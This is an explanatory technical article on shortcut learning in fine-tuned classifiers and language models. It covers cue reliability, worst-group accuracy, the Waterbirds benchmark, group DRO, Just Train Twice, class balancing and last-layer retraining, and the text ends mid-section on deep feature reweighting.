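# Fine-tuned models and partly reliable shortcuts: what happens when the correlation breaks

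## What a partly reliable shortcut is and how reliance on it is measured

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Suppose an engineer trains one on 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass; of the camels, 475 stand on sand. The classifier could learn to recognise the animals, or it could learn to tell grass from sand, which is easier and gives the right answer on 950 of the 1,000 photographs. Testing it on photographs of cows on beaches would show which of the two it had learned. More photographs from the same collection would hardly show this, because the background would give the right answer on 95% of those as well.

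Researchers call the background in this example a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from real systems. One classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, so knowing the hospital allows a reasonably good guess at the diagnosis. The shortcut is only partly reliable because that guess is still wrong for many patients.

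### The basic terms

A *shortcut*, or *cue*, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The *intended feature* defines the correct label and stays valid when the data change. In the example, it is the look of the animal. The shortcut's *reliability*, p, is the fraction of training examples containing the shortcut in which it points to the correct label, here 0.95. The other 50 photographs, 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass, are *counterexamples*, which are correctly labeled but have backgrounds that point to the wrong animal.

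A shortcut's reliability means little unless we compare it with the *uninformative level*, at which the shortcut carries no information about the label. This level is one half for two balanced classes and one quarter for a question with four options. With two balanced classes, a background that is right 50% of the time is useless, but one that is right 5% of the time is as informative as one that is right 95% of the time, provided we know to reverse its predictions.

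A *group* contains all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut. The photographs form four groups: 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 25 camels on grass and 475 camels on sand. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, contrast this measure with what ordinary training optimises. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), looks for the model f that minimises the average loss over all n training examples,

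(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss is a number that grows as the output for input xᵢ gets further from the label yᵢ. Groups do not appear in this formula. A classifier that looks only at the background has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, and the average gives the 50 photographs it gets wrong only a twentieth of the weight.

Papers use different terms for these ideas. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists "dataset biases", "group robustness" and "simplicity bias" among the names under which people have studied the problem. Many papers write "spurious feature" for the shortcut, "core feature" for the intended one and "minority examples" for counterexamples.

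*Pre-training* fits a large model to a huge general collection of text or images. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller data set, usually for a particular task. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the model's original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on inputs paired with the outputs it should produce. *Preference tuning* uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse; a common method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers or actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

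All of these methods score outputs without specifying which feature an output should depend on. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Of Chains and Gains* that if reinforcement learning on image-quality ratings rewards only agreement with human scores, anything that correlates with those scores can raise the reward as readily as image quality can.

### Why counterexamples do not settle the matter

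At p = 1, the training data contain no counterexamples, so they cannot separate the two rules. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and once location no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than guessing. Even a thousand times as many images of the same kind would not have contradicted what it had learned. The outcome depended on the network's design, because a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used this shortcut. Jia and Wu (2026) describe the same situation for language models in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which the annotation "(Reward: 5)" always stood beside the correct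 option, so solving the question and following the annotation always gave the same answer.

When p is below 1, the data contain evidence against the shortcut. A classifier that looks only at the background gets 50 photographs wrong, and each error adds to the loss, which should push the classifier towards using the animals and sometimes does. But a large model can also remove these errors by memorising the 50 photographs. It attaches the right label to accidental details of each one and still uses the background for the rest.

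Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the effect of memorisation in a simulation. Their shortcut was right on 90% of training examples and random at test. The intended feature always predicted the label, but they made its signal weaker, so the model learned it more slowly. In one version, the inputs contained only these two features. The model first learned the shortcut, which fitted most examples, and the remaining errors then made it switch to the intended feature. It ended up right whether or not the shortcut held. In the other version, each input also contained its own random noise, which made memorisation possible. The model again learned the shortcut first, but then used the noise to fit the exceptions. The training loss fell to zero, so training no longer pushed the model towards the intended feature, and it failed on new examples where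 the shortcut was wrong.

Perfect training accuracy on counterexamples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the task. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in a real image set, where the task was to tell whether a person is blond and the shortcut was gender. They gave the rare groups extra weight in training. Their smallest network still got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% at test. Much larger networks made no training errors, but on new images they got more than 60% of their worst group, blond men, wrong. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces part of the memorising to a small set of neurons. Disturbing them sharply lowers accuracy on the rare training examples and barely affects accuracy on the common ones.

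### When following the shortcut is the best rule

Memorising is one reason a model may prefer the shortcut. Another is that the shortcut sometimes predicts the training labels better. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Take two equally common classes and a background that is right 95% of the time. The animals are sometimes small or blurred, so the model reads them correctly only 90% of the time. The two kinds of error are independent. Out of 1,000 photographs:

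| Background | Model's reading of the animal | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 |
| right | wrong | 95 |
| wrong | right | 45 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 |

The two features point to the same class on 860 photographs and conflict on the other 140. If the background points to "cow" and the animal looks like a camel, the two can be weighed by their odds. The background is right 19 times for each time it is wrong, which gives odds of 19:1 for a cow. The reading of the animal gives odds of 9:1 for a camel. The combined odds are 19:9, or about two to one, for a cow, which agrees with the table (95 photographs against 45). So the best rule for this training distribution is to follow the background whenever the features conflict. Since they otherwise agree, this is the same as always following the background, which scores 95%, compared with 90% for reading the animal.

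The background rule's accuracy drops to 50% if the background becomes random at test time, and to 5% if the background matches the label only 5% of the time. A rule based on the animal is 90% accurate throughout.

Whether a shortcut of a given reliability is dangerous depends on how accurate the model is without it. Suppose the shortcut's reliability is p, and the model's accuracy is q when it uses only the intended feature. When the two conflict, the odds are p/(1−p) for the shortcut and q/(1−q) for the intended feature, so the model prefers the shortcut when p is greater than q. If q is 90%, any background more than 90% reliable wins, including one that is 95% reliable. If better training or sharper photographs raised q to 97%, that 95% background would lose, because the odds would be about 32:1 for the animal and 19:1 for the background.

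Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyzed a case with two binary features. When the intended feature is wrong 25% of the time and the shortcut is wrong 10% or 20% of the time, depending on the source of the data, a model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) gives the answer the shortcut points to. It is therefore wrong 90% of the time if the shortcut's reliability falls to 10%. When the intended feature is wrong only 10% of the time and the shortcut 20% or 25%, the model's answers follow the intended feature. In both cases the other feature still affects the model's confidence, with outputs closer to zero when the two features disagree, so a model whose answers all follow the shortcut may still have learned a good deal about the intended feature.

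*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports the original experiment behind this calculation, which used coloured images of handwritten digits. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit agreed with the label 75% of the time, while the colour agreed with it 80% or 90% of the time. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data. On test images where the colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it reached 17.1%, compared with 73.0% for a network that saw the images in grey. Noise in the labels limited q here, rather than any weakness of the network.

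Sagawa and colleagues' account of memorising also implies this switching point. They propose that large models tend towards the solution that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. In the cow and camel example, a model that uses the background has 50 exceptions to memorise per 1,000 photographs, and a model that uses the animals has 100. The account therefore predicts that the model will use the background as long as p is greater than q. They prove a version of this for linear models, where training settles on the smallest weights that fit the data. When the shortcut is much less noisy than the intended feature, the weights needed to fit the data through the shortcut grow with the number of counterexamples, while those needed to fit it through the intended feature grow with the size of the whole training set.

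Actual networks do not always switch at p = q, because the calculation treats both features as equally easy to learn and often they are not. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built data in which the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied on the shortcut more than they should have, and the excess was greater in deeper networks. For pre-trained models, the property corresponding to signal strength is extractability, which is how easily a feature can be read from the model's internal representations. Bayat and colleagues' theorem shows that if a linear classifier can memorise and the shortcut is sufficiently easy to learn, nearly all predictions on new examples will follow the shortcut even when it is right only slightly more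 than half the time.

This makes p = q a benchmark for judging a model, but a poor predictor of what any particular model will do. Some reliance on a shortcut is statistically justified by the training data, so Hermann and colleagues measure how closely a model's decisions track each feature, take the same measurement for the best possible classifier, and count only the difference as bias.

### Reliability, counterexamples and coverage

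Two data sets can have the same reliability and give a model very different opportunities to learn. Suppose a set has N examples and a share s of them carries the cue at all. The number of counterexamples is then N · s · (1 − p). Some invented cases:

| Training examples | Share carrying the cue | Reliability | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 95% | 5,000 |
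| 100,000 | 1% | 95% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 100% | 0 |

The data sets in the first two rows have the same best rule, but one has 5,000 exceptions to memorise and the other has 50. Raising p while holding N fixed also removes counterexamples, so an experimenter cannot tell from the result alone which change mattered. In the third row the cue is as reliable as before, but 99,000 examples do not carry it, and the model has to learn the task some other way on those. It may learn a conditional rule of following the cue where there is one and doing the task otherwise. The last row resembles one of Jia and Wu's training mixtures, in which only 61 of 6,000 questions carried the annotation and it was right on all 61. Describing that mixture as "one per cent annotated" gives the cue's frequency but not its reliability.

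In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) distinguish a cue's reliability, which they call "productivity", from its "coverage", the share of examples where the cue applies. Their task was to choose which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. Across the whole data set, the word "not" appeared in exactly one of the two statements in 64% of cases, and choosing that statement was right in 61% of those. In the training portion, which had 1,210 examples, coverage was 66% and reliability was 65%, leaving roughly 280 counterexamples. In the test portion, reliability was only 52%. A cue's reliability therefore depends on the data in which it is measured, and can differ even between two parts of one data set.

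A cue this weak could not have raised a model's accuracy much by itself, but there were others like it. BERT, a pre-trained language model, reached 71% accuracy in its best run when it saw only the two statements, without the claim or the reason, and 77% in its best run with the full argument. Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of each test argument, with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that every cue word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. The accuracy of BERT's best run fell to 53%.

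### Removing, randomising and reversing the cue

Mirroring the data is one way to break the correlation at test time. Experimenters commonly use three conditions, which measure different things. They can *remove* the cue from the input, or *randomise* it so that it is still present but uninformative, as Niven and Kao did. They can also *reverse* it so that it mostly or always points to a wrong label, as in the test with coloured digits.

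Li and colleagues ran all three on the same models. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to rate the quality of pictures, and appended an irrelevant text cue to each prompt. For about 90% of the training images, one variant of the cue appeared with high-quality pictures and the other with low-quality ones. The scores below are rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement in ordering and 0 is none.

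| Cue in the prompt | As in training | Removed | Randomised | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.799 |
| "Good" or "bad" image source | 0.881 | 0.781 | 0.550 | −0.027 |
| Suggested rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.878 | 0.760 | 0.521 | −0.011 |
| Neutral sentence, eight times or once | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.594 |

Control models, trained on the same pictures with the cues shuffled, scored between 0.81 and 0.83 in every condition. When the cue was a repeated sentence, the model matched its control with the cue removed, so a removal test alone would have found nothing wrong. Reversing the cue lowered its score by about 0.3. A model that has learned both features can do quite well without the cue, so removing it does not show which feature the model relies on when both are present. Jia and Wu found a wider gap in their multiple-choice models, which averaged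 72–78% accuracy with the annotation removed and 22–26% in a separate test that placed it on a random option.

Removing the cue also has practical problems. If every training example carried the cue, an input without it is unfamiliar to the model, and a drop in accuracy may reflect the unusual format more than any missing skill. Some cues also cannot be removed cleanly. An experimenter can delete a tag from a prompt, but a photo of a cow always has some background.

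Jia and Wu provide two measures for these conditions. *Cue-free accuracy* is accuracy when the shortcut is absent from the input. The *cue-follow rate* is how often a model gives the wrong answer that a misleading shortcut points to. The cue-follow rate needs a control, because a model can also give that answer through ordinary error. In the cow and camel example, a model that ignores the background would still have a cue-follow rate of 10% on counterexamples, because it sometimes misidentifies the animal. Jia and Wu's control models, fine-tuned without annotations, chose the misleadingly marked option on 12–16% of questions. A pre-trained model may also respond to a cue before fine-tuning. The model that Li and colleagues started from rated the same picture 0.82 points higher when the prompt included a suggested rating of 4.50 instead of 1.50. Training with a correlated cue raised the difference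 to 1.37, and training with shuffled cues reduced it to less than 0.01.

Average accuracy on data like the training data can hide nearly all of a model's reliance on a shortcut. If a model's accuracy is a when the cue is right and b when it is wrong, then its accuracy on test data where the cue is right a fraction r of the time is r·a + (1 − r)·b, provided nothing else about the data changes. For example, suppose one model has a = 100% and b = 0%, and another has a = 97% and b = 57%. At r = 0.95, both score 95%. At r = 0.5 they score 50% and 77%, and at r = 0.05 they score 5% and 59%.

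## Waterbirds: image classifiers and a background that is usually right

Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs with the same structure as the cow and camel example. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and it can use the background as a shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and it became a standard test of how image classifiers handle a partly reliable shortcut.

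The photographs came from a collection labelled by species. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, counted as waterbirds, and every other species counted as a landbird. Sagawa and colleagues cut each bird out of its picture and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean or lake, or of a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class got the matching background. The 4,795 training images form four groups of very different sizes:

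| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 73% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

The background therefore has a reliability of 0.95, with about 240 counterexamples. Because there are more than three landbirds for every waterbird, a land background is stronger evidence than a water background. About 98% of the images with a land background show landbirds, but only 85% of those with a water background show waterbirds. Waterbirds on land are the rarest group, and the background is most misleading for them.

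The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so it has enough images to measure accuracy on the groups that are rare in training. Average accuracies on Waterbirds usually weight the four groups by their shares of the training set, so they estimate accuracy on data with the same mix of groups as the training data.

### What ordinary fine-tuning learns

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet. After 300 passes through the data with ERM, it classified every training image correctly, including all the counterexamples. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

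In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) got better results from ERM by choosing the training settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. Their model's accuracy was 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The weighted average is again 97.3%. With the same four accuracies and the same mix of species, the average would be about 86% if the background were random, and about 74% if the background matched the wrong class 95% of the time.

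A model that used only the background would get every counterexample wrong, so this one had learned a good deal about birds. Early in training, the network is much closer to the background-only rule. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. Training to convergence raised worst-group accuracy to 60.0%. The network then correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but still misclassified four in ten new ones.

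### Training on the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the largest group loss. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, they alone determine the value of this objective, however well the model does on the 3,500 landbirds on land. The method needs a group label for every training image, but not for test images.

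An obvious algorithm would find the group with the highest loss at each step and train on that. Sagawa and colleagues wanted something more stable, so they kept a weight q_g for each group and changed the weights gradually. The weights always add up to one. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example.
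3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q · loss), where η_q is a small step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's new weight.

As an invented example, suppose all four weights are 0.25 and η_q is 0.1. The algorithm draws a waterbird on land, and the loss is 2. Step 3 multiplies this group's weight by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. After step 4, the group's weight is 0.29 and the other three are 0.24 each. A landbird on land with a loss of 0.05 would have barely changed the weights. Groups with high losses therefore gain weight over successive rounds, then lose it once their losses fall below those of the other groups.

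Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and two other data sets. In CelebA, the celebrity photographs mentioned earlier, the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

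| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example has a loss near zero in every group, so both the average loss and the worst-group loss are already close to their minimum, and reweighting the groups changes little. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO gained 17 points there even with standard training.

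Much larger gains came with *regularisation*, which means restricting how closely the model can fit the training data. An L2 penalty does this by adding a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues set that multiple at 1.0, which is 10,000 times the usual value. Early stopping meant one pass through the image data or three through the sentences. (On MultiNLI, stronger L2 penalties did not help.)

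The same restrictions made ERM much worse on the images. A restricted model cannot fit every example, and errors on the smallest groups add least to the average loss, which is all that ERM minimises. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group was 35.7%, while group DRO's was 97.5%. Regularisation can therefore increase reliance on the shortcut if the objective stays the same.

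Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the strongly penalised group DRO model, the gap was 15.4 points for waterbirds on land and 1.0 for landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant chosen on the validation set. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,500 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

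A simpler alternative fixes the weights in advance so that each group counts equally. With regularisation and stopping time tuned for every method, this upweighting reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. Equal weights do not account for some groups being harder to fit than others.

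In this comparison, Group DRO had an average accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 97.0% for ERM. Some drop in accuracy is expected while the correlation holds. For regression models, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on the shortcut.

Group DRO can work with imperfect group labels, though someone still has to suspect the right shortcut or something close to it. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

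### Why 240 counterexamples are not enough

Memorisation would explain the gap between perfect training accuracy and 60% accuracy on new images of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how this depends on model size. They computed features of the Waterbirds images with a fixed pre-trained network and trained classifiers of different sizes on those features, giving the rare groups extra weight. A small classifier that could not fit all the training data did best, with 73.4% accuracy on its worst group. No classifier large enough to fit all the training data got above 57.6% on its worst group.

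They then used simulated data to find out when larger models do worse. Each of 3,000 examples had a noisy intended feature and a noisy shortcut. The results depended on the shortcut's reliability and on the ratio of the noise in the intended feature to the noise in the shortcut. When the shortcut was 90% reliable and much less noisy than the intended feature, the best small model got 28.5% of its worst group wrong, and large models got about 55% wrong. Large models did better than small ones when the shortcut's reliability was 50%, and also when the shortcut was noisy enough. Both results fit the idea that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples.

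This account also explains why giving the rare groups extra weight did not fix the large models' errors on them. If a linear classifier can fit all the training data, long training without a penalty leads to the *maximum-margin* solution, which leaves the widest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Reweighting the examples doesn't change that solution, but deleting some of them can. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the data. Larger models then did better on both the average and the worst group. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the images got 15.1% of its worst group wrong, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the images.

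The noise-based account does not fully explain why models rely on the background in Waterbirds. A bird's appearance determines whether it is a waterbird, so in principle the intended feature is always right, and the p = q benchmark predicts that a model will follow it. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks where the intended feature always predicts the label, and identified two reasons why training still favours the shortcut.

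They call the first a *geometric skew*. A maximum-margin classifier is also the classifier with the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On real images, the weights needed to do this with the intended feature grow with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth but did not prove it, and they suspect it happens because larger samples contain more hard cases. Classifying all the images by their content therefore takes large weights. Using the shortcut for the majority, and image content only to correct the few counterexamples, takes much smaller weights, so the maximum-margin solution puts some weight on the shortcut.

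Let r be the size of the weights needed to sort only the counterexamples by content, divided by the size needed to sort all the examples. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

Reversing the shortcut on an example from the majority lowers its score by 2w. An example whose score was exactly 1 is then misclassified if w is more than one half, which the lower bound guarantees when r is below 1/16. With fewer counterexamples, r is smaller and the guaranteed reliance on the shortcut is larger. As the number of counterexamples approaches the size of the majority, r approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero, and the classifier ignores the shortcut.

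The second reason, a *statistical skew*, comes from training for a limited time. If the data contain only four distinct points, one for each combination of label and shortcut, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut at any reliability p below 1. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, would eventually reach that solution. But at the start all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps follow the average correlation and increase the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps have to undo this, but their corrections are small because the losses are small by then. The shortcut's influence relative to the intended feature shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving it would require squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million. The upper bound on this influence also contains the factor ln(p/(1−p)),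 which is 1.1 at a reliability of 75% and 2.9 at 95%.

To separate the two skews, Nagarajan and colleagues began with image sets in which the shortcut was right half the time. They then copied the examples that agreed with the shortcut until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. This raised the shortcut's reliability from 50% to 91% without changing the number of counterexamples. It also left the geometry unchanged, because copies add no new points. Neural networks trained on the copied data relied more on the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. In these experiments, higher reliability was enough to increase reliance on the shortcut.

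The theorems cover linear classifiers, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks to fail in further ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises slowly from 6.7% to 60.0%. This resembles the statistical skew, in which the model picks up the shortcut early in training and corrects it late.

### Finding the counterexamples without group labels

Labelling the background of every training image takes a lot of work and requires knowing about the shortcut beforehand. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) uses mistakes from early in ordinary training in place of these labels. It first trains a model with ERM for a limited number of passes and lists the training examples the model gets wrong. It then trains a new model on data in which each listed example appears many times and every other example appears once. The first round of training has to stop early because a fully trained model would make no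 mistakes on the training examples, leaving the list empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked best when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes.

| Method on Waterbirds | Group labels for training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| JTT | no | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | yes | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Over four data sets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO.

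Liu and colleagues also checked which images were on the Waterbirds list. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the list but only about 1% of the training set. Their published rates imply a list of roughly 260 images: about 50 waterbirds on land, 70 landbirds on water, 135 waterbirds on water and a handful of landbirds on land. More than half of the listed images were therefore waterbirds on their usual background, which are not counterexamples. The first model presumably misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class. They were still useful, since removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every listed image for a random one from the same group lowered it by less than a point. JTT thus works partly by finding counterexamples and partly by balancing the two classes.

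JTT still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the number of repetitions by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%, below that of well-tuned ERM. A small labelled set was enough, though. JTT reached 86.9% with 119 validation images and 76.0% with half as many.

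### Balancing the classes and enlarging the model

Balancing the classes requires only the class labels, so it is an attractive remedy when the groups are unknown. Three methods are common: *subsetting* deletes examples from the larger class until the classes are equal in size, *upsampling* draws examples from the smaller class more often, and *upweighting* multiplies the loss on the smaller class's examples. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared all three on pre-trained networks fine-tuned until they fit the training data almost completely.

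On CelebA, upsampling and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to a level no higher than without balancing. The same happened on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to memorisation. CelebA has 5.7 times as many non-blond people as blond ones, so upsampling uses each blond person 5.7 times as often in training as each non-blond one. Blond men are a small group within the blond class, so the model is trained on the same few repeatedly. Stopping training at the right moment appeared to prevent the collapse, but finding that moment takes careful tuning. JTT assumes that the first model is still failing on the rare groups when its training stops and that longer training improves them. LaBonte and colleagues conclude from the collapse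 that this assumption may hold only with suitable class balancing.

Subsetting helped on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds because the datasets have different group sizes. On CelebA, men and women are nearly equally common among the non-blond people, so the only small group is blond men. Subsetting keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from about 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, the larger class also contains a small group, the roughly 180 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of these. The background still matches the bird type 95% of the time in each class, but the number of counterexamples falls from about 240 to about 110.

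As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues proposed deleting part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one. On Waterbirds, keeping two landbirds for every waterbird gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, the best of the balancing methods. Subsetting remained best on CelebA, at 74.1%. They could usually pick the right method without group labels by looking at accuracy on the worst class. No single method suited every data set, and balancing can harm small transformers trained on a different kind of task.

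They also revisited model size, testing networks of 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, larger models usually did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among models that fitted the training data perfectly and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse, most clearly on CivilComments.

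This result differs from the 2020 finding that larger models do worse, but the two studies used different kinds of models. Sagawa and colleagues varied the width of a small network on CelebA and the size of a classifier on top of fixed features on Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of networks that had been pre-trained at each size. A larger pre-trained network may be better at recognising birds, which would make the intended feature easier to use. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a fine-tuned model will follow the shortcut.

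### How the methods compare in 2026

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested the older methods under harder conditions. They compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that had already learned a shortcut, using small data sets and very reliable shortcuts. They also kept the correlation in the validation data, as would normally happen when someone sets aside part of a biased collection.

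Two of the methods were group DRO, applied here after ordinary training instead of from the start, and deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data. The other three use tools for explaining a model's decisions. Two of these find the direction in the network's internal representations that corresponds to the shortcut, then either remove it or penalise the model for responding to it. The three explanation-based methods generally did better than the two older ones, and *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) gave the most consistent improvement.

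CFKD creates the missing counterexamples. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the classifier's decision. A human expert, or an unbiased model in the expert's place, then judges whether the object itself has changed. If only the shortcut has changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. On Waterbirds, if the generator turned the forest behind a landbird into a lake, the result would be a new training image of a landbird on water. The method can therefore work even at p = 1, where group DRO has no examples of the rare groups to train on. It needs no group labels, but the expert's judgements supply similar information. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence for its lead.

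Most of the other methods depend on group labels. Delzer and Bender ran them once with correct labels and once with labels from an automatic tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the classifier's decision. The tool performed poorly when the shortcut was complex or the rare groups were very small.

They also found that choosing settings became unreliable because the validation sets contained so few counterexamples. The published scores on Waterbirds avoid this problem because its validation set, like its test set, splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. If the validation set's roughly 1,200 images had the same group shares as the training set, only about 14 would show waterbirds on land, and classifying one of them differently would change the measured worst-group accuracy by seven points.

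## Retraining only the last layer of a classifier that took the shortcut

A network that fails on waterbirds on land has often still learned to recognise waterbirds, so it may not be necessary to change how the whole network is trained, as Group DRO and JTT do. ResNet50 turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called its *representation*. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If it gives large weights to numbers that reflect the background, the network will classify images by background even when other numbers distinguish waterbirds from landbirds well.

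In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) checked this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how reliably the background predicted the type of bird. They then tested the networks on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Reliability of the background in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
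|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any counterexamples, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a full picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network computes the two contributions almost separately, and the background's contribution is often too large.

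### Deep feature reweighting

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) keeps the representation and learns new weights for it. Kirichenko and colleagues proceed as follows:

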